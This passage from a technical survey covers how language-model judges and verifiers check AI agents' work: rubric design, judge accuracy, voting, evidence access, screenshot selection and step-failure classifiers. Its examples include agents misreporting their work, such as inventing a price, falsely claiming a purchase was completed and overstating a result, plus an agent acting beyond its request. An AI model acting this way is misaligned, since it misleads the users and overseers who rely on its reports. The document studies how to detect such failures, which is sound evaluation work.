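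A score of 0.7 for "Is the sum correct?" could mean that the sum is nearly right or that the judge is 70% sure. Anyone who wants a verdict has to pick a cut-off. The choice matters less in VeriLA, because the scores go into a classifier that can learn its own cut-offs, but it matters a great deal when a team uses the judge's answers directly.

Wide numerical scales also seem to make agreement harder. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared ratings by people and models on several scales and found the closest agreement on a 0-5 scale and the weakest on 0-10. Rao and Callison-Burch left continuous scores out of their toolkit. In their chatbot test, a judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion. On four criteria with ordered levels, it chose the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time, although it was usually within one level.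 Because the test had only one yes-or-no criterion, the difference could come from the subject matter as much as the scale.

Finer scores are most clearly useful as training rewards. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models with rewards from a judge. Ratings from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties than true-or-false verdicts and led to a better model in 10 of 16 comparisons. But the ratings were not consistently more accurate, and with the stronger of the two judges they were less accurate in all four settings. Accuracy here means agreement with gold labels that came from a vote of three larger models.

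Yes or no is the better choice for most criteria in a verifier. When quality comes in degrees, the prompt should describe the levels, as Huang and colleagues did by writing out what a 1, a 3 and a 5 would look like for every part of every task. A "cannot assess" answer, which Rao and Callison-Burch allow, is also useful because the judge then doesn't have to guess when the material is insufficient. The team can decide whether to skip the criterion, count it as failed or send it to a person.

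VeriLA's template doesn't request a reason for each score. A short reason makes verdicts easier for people to review, but where it appears may affect accuracy. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared judges that gave a reason before the verdict, after it, or not at all. In five of eight settings, judges were most accurate when they gave the verdict before the reason. They suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then follow it. Their judges were small models, and the result may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

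### How often judges are right about one criterion

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, the most detailed test of judges on agents' work. It contains 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion, each with a human label for whether the output meets the criterion. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports averaging about 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and the other 843 concern coding trajectories averaging about 49,400.

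Two groups of people labelled every pair independently. They agreed on 90.4% (kappa 0.81), and the team settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. Before the labelling, the team removed criteria without a definite answer, such as one that asked for the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date. The results therefore apply to clear criteria, and judges would probably do worse on vague ones.

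Peng and colleagues tested 18 models, giving each model one criterion per call. They report balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of criteria, because the numbers of met and unmet criteria are uneven. The coding agents met 698 of their 843 criteria.

| | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
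| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human labellers, average | 94.5 | 90.5 |

Gemini was the best judge of reports and GPT-5.4 the best judge of trajectories. Both came close to the human average, but that average is slightly inflated because the final labels came from the same people's work. On trajectories, GPT-5.4 scored between the two groups of people, who scored 94.8 and 86.2. All these models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

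Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, was less than two points behind GPT-5.4 on reports but more than 15 behind on trajectories. A team that chooses a cheap judge by testing it on short texts could be badly wrong about how well it handles long agent records.

Peng and colleagues read the judges' mistakes and found two main types. In the first, the judge accepts work that only partly meets a criterion, which leads to false passes. One criterion required an agent to combine similar software tests into a single test with different inputs. The agent combined only some of them, but GPT-5.4 marked the criterion as met. In the second, the judge adds requirements that aren't in the criterion, which leads to false alarms. One report described a filter that stops an AI coding tool from reproducing public code. The human labellers accepted this description, but Claude Opus 4.7 rejected it because the report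 didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

How strict a model is as a judge can depend on the material. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding trajectories, where it often treated optional conditions as compulsory, but lenient about research reports. A judge's strictness on past tasks is therefore a poor guide to how strict it will be on a new one.

### Strict or flexible wording

Peng and colleagues tried to address these errors by changing how strict the prompt was, testing six models on a fixed fifth of the benchmark. The strict prompt required an output to meet the criterion explicitly and completely, while the flexible prompt allowed equivalent wording.

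Neither version helped consistently on research reports, where no score moved by more than four points. Scores changed more on coding trajectories. Strict wording raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, one of the stronger models, by 9.2. Flexible wording lowered the scores of five of the six models. However, the sample was small enough that a few changed verdicts could move a score by several points. If it had the same share of failed criteria as the full benchmark, it contained only about 30 coding criteria that the agent had failed.

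No general instruction about strictness works for every judge, and a team using a weaker model as the judge should test several instructions. Writing the strictness into the criteria may work better. For example, "States the revenue in dollars, to the nearest million" specifies where the judge must be exact, whereas a general instruction to be strict applies to everything.

The rules that Peng and colleagues gave their human labellers could also go into a judge's prompt, so that the judge and the labellers at least assess the same thing. For example, an agent's plan to do something doesn't count as having done it, and a criterion isn't met just because no violation is visible.

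### One criterion per call or several

VeriLA's judge scores all of a step's criteria in one call. Each kind of step has three to five criteria, so scoring each one separately would cost more. The 1,975 steps from the school word problems would need about 5,900 to 9,900 calls instead of 1,975.

How much putting several criteria in one call lowers accuracy depends on the material. When Peng and colleagues put two to four criteria in a call about a research report, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. On coding trajectories, every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria. With five, Kimi K2.6 lost about 20 points and GLM-5.1 lost 35. GLM-5.1 had scored 80.8 on the full set of trajectories with single-criterion calls, so a loss of that size would leave it no better than guessing.

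Peng and colleagues attribute the losses to the amount of evidence. In a trajectory, the facts relevant to one criterion may be spread over dozens of actions, failures and repairs, and the judge has to find a different set of facts for each criterion. The team also assigned random verdicts to any answer its program couldn't read, which may also explain some of the loss.

Another reason to judge each criterion in a separate call is the halo effect, in which a good or bad impression on one criterion influences the verdicts on others. Rao and Callison-Burch make separate calls the default in their toolkit for this reason. They also note that caching, which lets a model provider reuse its processing of the shared part of a prompt, reduces the extra cost.

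Judging one criterion per call is clearly safer for long trajectories, but batching criteria may be good enough for short steps like those in the ducks problem. A team can test this by judging a few hundred labelled steps both ways.

### Repeated votes

A judge can give different verdicts on the same material, so it can help to run it several times and take the majority verdict. If each run is independent and has probability *p* of being right about a criterion, the majority of three votes is right when all three or exactly two are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The same calculation for more votes gives these results.

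| Votes | Right 80% of the time on one run | Right 30% of the time on one run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% |
| 3 | 90% | 22% |
| 5 | 94% | 16% |
| 9 | 98% | 10% |

Voting helps when the judge is usually right about a criterion, but if it is usually wrong, perhaps because it misreads the criterion, more votes make the wrong verdict more likely.

Peng and colleagues found both effects. On coding trajectories, five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 4.3 points and Kimi K2.6's by 3.0. On research reports, no model gained more than 1.2 points with any number of votes. Most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes. On coding trajectories, GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine.

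The explanation is that GPT-OSS-120B often repeated the same mistakes from run to run. Over nine runs, it was wrong more often than right on about 20% of the coding criteria. On those criteria, a single run was correct only 10.5% of the time. Voting over three runs still gave the correct answer by luck 6.5% of the time, but voting over five did so only 4.4% of the time.

A judge can be very consistent and still often wrong. Tkachenko and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini eight times on the same criteria, and its verdicts agreed 97.2% of the time, for a kappa of 0.94. But its kappa with experts was only 0.58 on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs from professional tasks in areas such as finance and physics. Voting across runs could do very little to improve agreement with experts, because the verdicts rarely changed from one run to the next.

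The judge's errors explain only part of the gap. When people without specialist training relabelled 367 of the criteria, they agreed with the experts 64% of the time, while GPT-5 mini agreed with them 72.5% of the time. Some criteria were evidently hard to apply without expert knowledge, and some expert labels may be open to dispute.

### Using a different model as a second judge

A different model might avoid a mistake that one model keeps making. Peng and colleagues found that the sets of errors made by their three leading judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped on average by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding trajectories.

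These low figures don't show that the errors are independent. If two judges each got 8% of criteria wrong independently, both would be wrong on 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of criteria, and at least one would be wrong on 15.4%. Dividing the first number by the second gives an overlap of about 4%. If Peng and colleagues calculated overlap this way, the models shared several times as many errors as chance would produce.

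*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found much stronger evidence of shared errors. The study tested language-model judges from three companies alongside Jev, a classifier-like model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the other judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with ideal cut-offs.

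The two studies used different material, which may explain part of the difference. Most of Rao and Callison-Burch's criteria had several levels and concerned qualities such as how well written an essay was. If all the models apply a harsher standard than the human raters did, they will make the same "errors". This is less likely with RuVerBench's yes-or-no criteria.

A second model also has to be accurate enough to help. In the *Autorubric* chatbot test, a majority vote of three different models chose the exact label 57.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best of the three alone. One of the three, Llama-3.1-8B, was right only 19.4% of the time. Running one model several times had small and mixed effects. It raised the best model's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 2.1 to 5.4, but lowered the third model's by 2.0 to 4.1.

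Disagreement between two good judges shows where a person should look, even when combining their votes doesn't help. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two models judge reports from three research agents, the models disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, compared with about 15% of those for listing items or going into depth. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both judges may have made the same mistake.

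The *Autorubric* toolkit also reports kappa separately for each criterion. For criteria with ordered levels, it weights kappa so that a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Separate figures can reveal a weakness that an overall score hides. In the chatbot test, the judge was right about response length 81% of the time, but it recognised 70% of the responses that were too short and only 14% of those that were too long. A team that needed to catch long-winded answers would do better to count the words with a program.

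## Giving the judge the evidence it needs

Even a well-worded criterion leads to bad verdicts when the agent or the judge lacks information. The verifier should report when an agent's step didn't have enough information to do its work, because that is a fault in the agent system. If the judge doesn't have enough information to decide, the fault is in the verifier itself.

### What the step received

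The context sufficiency criterion covers whether the agent had the information it needed. Suppose step 2 of the ducks problem crashes, so its result, the 13 eggs left after breakfast, never reaches step 3. Step 3's agent is told to subtract the baking eggs from those left after breakfast, but it receives only the number of baking eggs, 4. Sung and colleagues tell their agents to work from memory as best they can when information is missing. An agent that does so might assume a dozen eggs and return 12 − 4 = 8. It has followed its instruction, subtracted correctly and used the right format, but the answer should be 9.

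Whether a judge catches this depends on what is in its own prompt.

| | Judge sees the inputs, instruction and answer | Judge sees only the instruction and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step received 13 and 4, returned 9 | Can pass the step | Cannot tell whether 9 is right |
| Step received only 4, returned 8 | Can fail it on context sufficiency | Cannot tell whether 8 is wrong |

But a judge that sees the whole word problem can work out the 13 itself and overlook that the step never had it. The prompt should therefore mark which material the step received, and the context question should refer only to that material. Similarly, the judge in *CoLFA* (2026), a method for finding the step that caused a failure, sees how the run ended but assesses each action by the information available at the time.

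### Tracing an error to its source

When several connected steps fail, the best place to look for the cause is a failed step that had all the information it needed. In the earlier version of the ducks problem, where step 2 returned 12 instead of 13, steps 3 and 4 failed only on context sufficiency. Step 2 had received the right numbers, so the error began there. If step 2 had returned 13 and step 3 still hadn't received it, the fault would be in how the system passes results between steps.

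In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave agents long chains of simple operations and controlled which earlier results each step could see. In one 64-step run of additions, 45 steps were wrong, but none was an independent arithmetic mistake. Nineteen lacked a result they needed, and the other 26 added correctly but started from a number that was already wrong. A verifier that checked only the answers would have reported 45 failures without showing that missing information caused them.

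They also tested the cause directly in a task where agents had to recall stored values. Restoring the missing value raised accuracy on the affected steps to 100% for all four models. Accuracy averaged 11.3% with nothing added and was 0% with an irrelevant value of the same length. A team can use the same test by rerunning a failed step with the missing input added.

VeriLA's criterion covers both missing and wrong inputs, but it may be worth splitting into two questions. "Did every input arrive?" checks the hand-over between steps. "Did the steps that produced these inputs pass?" checks the earlier steps themselves, and a program can answer it from the plan graph and the earlier verdicts.

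Many agents work without a plan graph, so the links between steps have to come from the record of the run. *DeFA* (2026) describes a method that uses a graph of how errors spread through the run. For each plausible source of the failure, a language model assesses whether the agent could have acted correctly at that step and whether the run would then have succeeded. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 outputs the resulting count. The method attributes the failure to step 16, as the human annotators did, because the second agent had the information it needed but used it wrongly.

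An agent that can look things up is partly responsible for its own context. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failures on each of two agent benchmarks, ALFWorld and AppWorld. In 8 of the ALFWorld failures and 11 of the AppWorld ones, the agent acted before it had obtained information it needed. Some agents found the right document but wrote code based on a guess about its format without opening it. When an agent can look things up, the criterion should also cover whether the agent could have obtained the information it lacked at that step.

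### Judging sufficiency

Systems that answer questions from retrieved documents have a similar problem. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if and only if its information supports a plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

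Under this definition, the judge doesn't need to know the right answer, and a context can be sufficient even if it contains a false fact. So a step that received 12 eggs instead of 13 would have sufficient context here, but not in Sung and colleagues' illustration.

Joren and colleagues tested whether a model could apply their definition to 115 difficult question-context pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels 93% of the time with one example in its prompt and 87% without it. The test was small, and fact-checking results are much less encouraging. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites a competition in which no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. Those systems also had to find the evidence themselves, which may explain some of the difference.

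The larger models that Joren and colleagues tested still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Some questions had only two possible answers, and in many other cases the model had already learned the answer in training. A failed context criterion is therefore better treated as a sign that the answer may be wrong than as proof that it is. Models also gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient. To predict which answers were wrong, Joren and colleagues combined the context check with the model's own confidence.

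A team testing its judge on this criterion has to create some steps with insufficient context. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) points out that deleting an input may make the test too easy, because a judge could notice that the context is shorter without reading it. For step 3 of the ducks problem, the team could instead replace "eggs left after breakfast: 13" with "price per egg: 2". The step would still receive two numbers, so the judge would have to notice that one is the wrong quantity.

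### Reading the record or opening the files

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two gaps in a judge's evidence. The record may leave out something about the outside world, such as the contents of a file or whether a program runs. The verdict may also depend on a fact the judge doesn't know, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. A judge that only reads its prompt can't fill either gap, so some newer verifiers are agents that can open files and look things up.

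The banking study, *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, tested how much this helps. Its dataset, BankerVerifierBench, was released in November 2026 and contains 24 tasks, such as building a valuation model, that take a banker about five hours on average. The agents hand in spreadsheets, slides and other documents. Two investment bankers independently judged each of the 2,464 expert-written criteria, agreeing on 92.1% of them (kappa 0.82), and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements.

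The study compared four verifiers:

- The *Autorubric* toolkit reads the agent's trajectory but can't open the finished files.
- Archipelago, the verifier released with the APEX-Agents benchmark, works out which files changed, extracts their contents as text and gives that text to a judge.
- Agent-as-a-Judge locates and reads files by following a fixed workflow.
- Gandalf, which the researchers built themselves, is an agent that decides which files to open and which checks to run. It works on a copy of the agent's workspace and can't alter the original.

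The researchers also ran all four on 24 personal-productivity tasks, such as managing a calendar and messaging contacts, with 396 criteria. The table gives the results with Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model. F1 treats unmet criteria as the positive class, and cost is the price of the model calls for all 24 tasks.

| | Banking: wrong verdicts | F1 | Cost | Productivity: wrong verdicts | F1 | Cost |
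|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 9.2% | 0.864 | $9.81 | 5.3% | 0.955 | $7.68 |
| Archipelago | 10.3% | 0.852 | $46.73 | 21.8% | 0.842 | $1.53 |
| *Autorubric* | 11.1% | below 0.864 | $80.92 | 7.6% | 0.934 | $1.43 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 18.5% | 0.702 | $53.25 | 19.8% | 0.827 | $12.12 |

On the banking tasks, the difference between Gandalf and Archipelago was not statistically significant, but Gandalf cost about a fifth as much. With GPT-5.4, the gap in F1 was much wider, at 0.892 to 0.765. *Autorubric* was expensive because it resends the whole trajectory for every criterion. With GPT-5.4, a single task cost $189, compared with $14.36 to produce all 24 pieces of banking work, and the researchers stopped the run.

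Archipelago and *Autorubric* swapped ranks on the productivity tasks, probably because the evidence was in a different place. Much of a banking agent's work is in its documents, which Archipelago can extract. A productivity agent sends messages and creates events, which appear in the trajectory as tool calls but may leave no trace in a document. A judge that can't see these actions may conclude that they never happened. Archipelago wrongly rejected about 80 of the 160 criteria that the agents had met, while Gandalf wrongly rejected about six. A team should check where its agents leave evidence before choosing a verifier.

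F1 scores aren't comparable between the two sets of tasks. A verifier that called every criterion unmet would score 0.504 on the banking tasks and 0.747 on the productivity tasks, because a larger share of the productivity criteria really were unmet.

Letting the judge open files also weakens the case for judging one criterion per call. In the main comparison, Gandalf judged about 50 criteria per session, so it could reuse what it had already read. Batches of 16 raised F1 only from 0.862 to 0.880 and cost two and a half times as much. Batches of four had an F1 of 0.870 and cost $71.85.

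### What extra guidance and tools added

The researchers expected Gandalf to benefit from a page of guidance on banking conventions, written once for all the tasks, and from access to the agent's own data tools, such as the market database. They tested Gandalf with and without each, with 16 criteria per session.

| | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| With data tools | 0.877 | 0.881 |
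| Without data tools | 0.873 | 0.877 |

These F1 scores are too close to show any effect. The guidance did make Gandalf stricter, so it caught more unmet criteria but also raised more false alarms. The tools may have added little because the workspace already contained the market data the agents had used. Many criteria also contained the expected figure, such as "within ±5% of $102.1bn". Guidance and tools could still matter for tasks whose criteria leave such facts out.

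RewardKit, a separately developed verifier that also opens the files itself, showed the same pattern. With GPT-5.4-Mini, it scored 0.885 with its default inputs and 0.884 after the researchers added the trajectory, the tools and a shorter version of the guidance. Most of the accuracy in both systems probably comes from letting the judge inspect the work. The study doesn't prove this, because the verifiers it compared differ in several ways. Gandalf's design was also based on an analysis of an earlier version of the same banking rubrics, which may have given it an advantage on those tasks.

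Some criteria were hard for every verifier. On the 227 banking criteria that required tracing a value from one place to another, such as from a spreadsheet to a slide, error rates ranged from 14.1% to 28.8%, and *Autorubric* had the lowest even though it couldn't open the files. On the 406 criteria about visual style, error rates ranged from 16.1% to 25.0%. By contrast, Gandalf was wrong on only 4.8% of the criteria about whether a stated figure matched its source. Access to the files is not enough for tracing values, and a program that compares the two cells or labels may do better when whoever writes the criterion can specify both locations.

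### Finding the right screenshots

An agent that uses a web browser leaves a long series of screenshots, and the decisive one may appear anywhere in it. Some older verifiers give the judge every screenshot at once, which makes the decisive one easy to overlook. Others show only the last few and can miss what happened earlier. The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues published in April 2026, selects screenshots separately for each criterion.

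In one task, the agent had to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. A model scored each screenshot's relevance to each criterion. Here are four rows of the scores.

| Screenshot | Identify the face wash | Find it on Amazon | Progress the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

For each criterion, the verifier keeps the highest-scoring screenshots, up to a fixed number. If two have the same score, it ranks the later one higher, because that one is more likely to show the current state of the page. It can also discard low-scoring screenshots that came before a highly relevant one. A separate call then examines each selected screenshot for evidence about the criteria it matched.

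Each relevance-scoring call scores one screenshot against all the criteria, and these calls can run in parallel. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 calls, 47 of them for relevance scoring. Rosset and colleagues suggest using a smaller model for relevance scoring.

The verifier scores the agent's work against the rubric twice, first from the agent's written actions alone and then with the selected screenshots added, because a judge that sees everything at once may use a screenshot to justify a claim the agent had no basis for. A difference between the two scores marks a claim for closer inspection, and the screenshots take precedence over the agent's account. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the paper's abstract, which the agent had opened, gave 2.8%.

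Missing evidence needs rules of its own, because it sometimes supports the agent's claim:

- An agent states a price that appears in no screenshot. This is a failure, because the agent made the price up.
- An agent names the top ice hockey team in a conference after checking only one of its two divisions. This is also a failure, because the agent didn't look at everything it needed.
- An agent reports that a business has no online booking, and none of the pages it viewed shows any. This is acceptable, because online booking isn't something every business is known to offer.

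When evidence is chosen by criterion, the judge can miss mistakes that no criterion covers. For example, one agent was asked only to compare delivery options for a car part, but it also put the part in the shopping cart. The Universal Verifier therefore separately checks for actions the user didn't request.

Rosset and colleagues attribute much of their verifier's closer agreement with people to the screenshot method. Giving two older verifiers the same underlying model closed only part of the gap, but those verifiers also lacked rubrics, so the comparison doesn't show how much the screenshot method contributed.

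### Scoring a blocked purchase

The Universal Verifier bases its process score and outcome verdict on this evidence. The process score is the fraction of available points the agent earned, counting only the criteria that apply. The outcome verdict is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Suppose the face wash rubric gives 3 points for identifying the product, 3 for finding it on Amazon and 4 for progressing the purchase (these points are invented). The agent finds the right product, but a login page stops it, as in the earlier example, this time before it can add the product to the cart. The agent reports the problem. It couldn't control the login page, so it loses no points and its process score is (3 + 3 + 4) / 10 = 100%. The outcome is still a failure because the user has no face wash in the cart.

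Other versions of the same run would score differently.

| What the agent did | Points | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the login page | 3 + 3 + 4 | 100% | Failure |
| Claimed the product was in the cart, despite the login page | 3 + 3 + 0 | 60% | Failure |
| Chose the wrong face wash and put it in the cart | 0 + 3 + 4 | 70% | Failure |
| Put the right face wash in the cart and stopped for permission to pay | 3 + 3 + 4 | 100% | Success |

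The first three runs look equally bad if judged only by outcome. The process score shows that the first agent did nothing wrong, so the developer should provide a login instead of changing the agent. The process score alone would not distinguish the first run from the last, although only the last gave the user what they wanted. For a yes-or-no verdict on process, Rosset and colleagues set the pass mark at 80%, which the second and third runs would miss.

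The first two runs also show why the judge needs the screenshots. An agent that gave up too early could claim that a login page had stopped it, and the judge couldn't tell from the agent's report alone whether the page had appeared.

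## Using criterion scores as inputs to a small classifier

The judge gives the "9 apples" step in VeriLA a 1 for accuracy, a 0 for sufficient context and a 1 for format, but these scores still have to be turned into a decision about whether the step succeeded.

### Fixed rules and their weaknesses

The strictest rule passes a step only if it meets every criterion, so "9 apples" fails. Averaging the criterion scores gives it 0.67, so it passes if the cut-off is 0.5.

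The all-criteria rule rejects more correct steps as criteria are added, because the judge can make a mistake on each one. If a judge is right about each criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a correct step passes three criteria with probability 0.95³ = 86%, so about one correct step in seven is wrongly rejected. With ten criteria only 60% of correct steps pass, and with fifty only 8%. False passes are rare. A step that fails one of three criteria is accepted only if the judge misses that failure and is right about the other two, which happens 0.05 × 0.95² = 4.5% of the time.

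Averaging criterion scores can let minor criteria outweigh an essential one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one response correctly names Paris as the capital of France, and another gets the capital wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, the wrong response scores higher. An average can also credit the same thing several times when criteria overlap.

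Many benchmarks compromise by using a gate, a criterion that an output must meet before anything else counts. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for browser agents, gives zero if any critical criterion fails and otherwise averages the rest. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that checks agents' records. It takes a weighted average but caps it at the lowest score among the critical checks. Suppose accuracy and context are critical and have weight 3 each, while format has weight 1. The weighted average for "9 apples" is (3 + 0 + 1) / 7 = 0.57, and the cap lowers it to 0.

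Gates make sense when nothing can compensate for a failure. In a machining task from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the cutting program must pass a collision check before the shape of the part earns any points. *DeliverBench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage professional projects, gives its fatal criteria a weight of zero and checks them separately from the score. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging Tasks?* (2026), a conversation passes only if the agent resolved, correctly transferred or correctly declined the request, scored at least 4 out of 5 for following the workflow, and invented no actions.

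But gates also discard information. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, replaced its gate with a softer penalty after finding that the gate often gave no credit for partial progress. A gate can also lower one agent's score more than another's. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), strict scoring lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 50.18 to 38.53, but o3-deep-research's only from 61.51 to 61.44. Claude had a zero on at least one criterion in 29 of its 70 attempts, compared with 7 for o3.

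With all of these rules, someone decides which criteria are critical without knowing how well the judge assesses them. If the judge often scores context 0 when the agent had all the context it needed, a gate on context will reject good steps. A classifier trained on labelled steps can learn to give that score less weight and can also use other evidence.

### The input row for "9 apples"

Sung and colleagues turn each step into one row of numbers. The row for "9 apples" could look like this, with criterion scores from their example and invented confidence and position values.

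| Group | Column | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Step type | Add | 1 |
| | Each of the eight other types | 0 |
| Criteria | Accuracy | 1 |
| | Context sufficiency | 0 |
| | Format | 1 |
| | Relevance, coverage, clarity | Don't apply |
| Agent's confidence | Stated by the agent | 0.90 |
| | Average probability of the tokens it wrote | 0.95 |
| | Two measures of how the probability was spread over alternative tokens | 0.93, 0.20 |
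| Evaluator's confidence | Stated by a separate model | 0.60 |
| | Probability that model gave to "TRUE" | 0.70 |
| Repeated runs | Share of five new answers that match the original | 0.80 |
| | Average stated and token-based confidence of selected answers | 0.90, 0.94 |
| Position in the plan | Number of steps that feed into this one | 1 |
| | Shortest distance from the start | 1 |

The confidence columns rest on the assumption that an agent is more likely to be wrong when it is unsure. For the repeated runs, the same model answers the same prompt five more times with more randomness. An agent that returns 9 four times and 12 once is less reliable than one that always returns 9. The position columns may help because a step that depends on several others can inherit a mistake from any of them.

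The last two repeated-run columns average confidence over the new answers "identified as correct", but Sung and colleagues don't explain how they identify them. If they compared the answers with the known solution, the columns would give the classifier information that it wouldn't have in real use. They more likely meant answers that match the original answer, and these columns turned out to matter little.

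Of the full row's 26 features, 20 are step types (nine), confidence measures (nine) and position measures (two), which leaves six for the criteria. The nine agents' criteria have eight different names, so the researchers may have merged "correctness" with "accuracy" and "completeness" with "coverage" to get six.

### Criteria that don't apply

Every row of the classifier's input needs the same columns, even though some criteria apply only to certain steps. For example, a filter step has a relevance criterion, but an addition step doesn't. Sung and colleagues create a column for every criterion that any agent uses, but they don't state what value they enter when a criterion doesn't apply. If they enter 0, it could mean either that the step scored 0 on the criterion or that the criterion didn't apply.

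| Step | Type: add | Type: filter | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1 | 0 | 0 (doesn't apply) |
| Filter that kept an irrelevant item | 0 | 1 | 0 (failed) |

The step-type columns resolve most of this ambiguity. A decision tree can split on step type first, then on relevance only for filter steps. In a logistic regression, which adds up weighted columns, every addition step has the same 0 for relevance, so the weight for "add" accounts for that 0. A tree has to learn the distinction from data, though, and may fail to do so with few labelled steps.

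The ambiguity is worse when a criterion applies to only some steps of the same type. For example, the rewritten "identify operands" criterion about naming prices doesn't apply to problems without prices. A step from such a problem and a step that names a price badly would both have type "identify operands" and a 0 in the criterion's column, so the classifier couldn't use that column to tell them apart.

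A second column for each conditional criterion solves this.

| | Applies | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Price named properly | 1 | 1 |
| Price named badly | 1 | 0 |
| No prices in the problem | 0 | 0 |

A "cannot assess" answer also needs its own value. Missing evidence may itself predict failure, and converting the answer to 0.5 would make it indistinguishable from a half-met criterion.

### Training the classifier

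Sung and colleagues trained eight kinds of model: logistic regression, a linear classifier fitted by stochastic gradient descent, a decision tree, a random forest, AdaBoost, XGBoost, naive Bayes and a small neural network. They fitted each one separately on four datasets using five-fold cross-validation, in which a model trains on four-fifths of the data and predicts the remaining fifth, once for each fifth.

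The random forest did best, with an average accuracy of 0.88. A decision tree sorts steps by checking one column at a time, such as whether accuracy is 0 and then whether fewer than three of the five new answers matched. A random forest trains many trees, here 100, on random samples of the steps and combines their predictions. Each tree can use only some of the columns at each split, so the trees make different mistakes.

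| Dataset | Training steps | Test steps |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 778 | 195 |
| Date Understanding | 327 | 82 |
| Object Counting | 211 | 53 |
| Multi-step Arithmetic | 578 | 145 |

These datasets are small: in the Object Counting test set, each wrong verdict changes accuracy by almost two points. Choosing the best of eight models on the same data also makes the winner look slightly better than it is.

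A random forest can capture combinations that a plain weighted sum can't, such as low confidence mattering only when the context was insufficient. Whether this helps depends on the features. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) used properties of coding tasks to predict whether any agent would solve them. Its random forest reached an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.750 for logistic regression. AUC, also called AUROC, is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance level.

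### What an accuracy of 0.88 means

Sung and colleagues don't report what share of the steps failed, so readers can't tell from the accuracy of 0.88 whether the classifier finds failures. At that accuracy, 12 of 100 verdicts are wrong, and in the worst case all 12 are failed steps that the classifier passed.

| Failed steps out of 100 | Accuracy of passing everything | Failures caught at 88% accuracy, worst case |
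|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 0% |
| 12 | 88% | 0% |
| 20 | 80% | 40% |
| 50 | 50% | 76% |

The result is good if half the steps failed, but if 12% failed, a verifier that passed every step would do equally well. A low failure rate is plausible because the agents ran on GPT-4o and many of their steps were simple sums.

Accuracy can also be misleading when most outputs fail. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a language-model judge flagged 97% of agent runs as failures, including all 64 successes. The study had at least 642 runs, so the judge's accuracy was at least 87% even though it recognised no successes. Using the judge's probability of failure instead of its written verdict gave an AUROC of 0.433, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers tested only one judge with one prompt, and the judge couldn't inspect the database that determined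 success.

A classifier that uses step type and plan position can also score well without examining the output. If "identify operands" often fails and "add" rarely does, the classifier can do well by flagging every "identify operands" step and passing every "add" step. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises this concern about predictors for whole runs, citing one that reached an AUROC of 0.841 on software problems using only facts available before the agent started. Such a predictor helps in deciding which tasks to check, but it doesn't show which of two runs on the same task went wrong.

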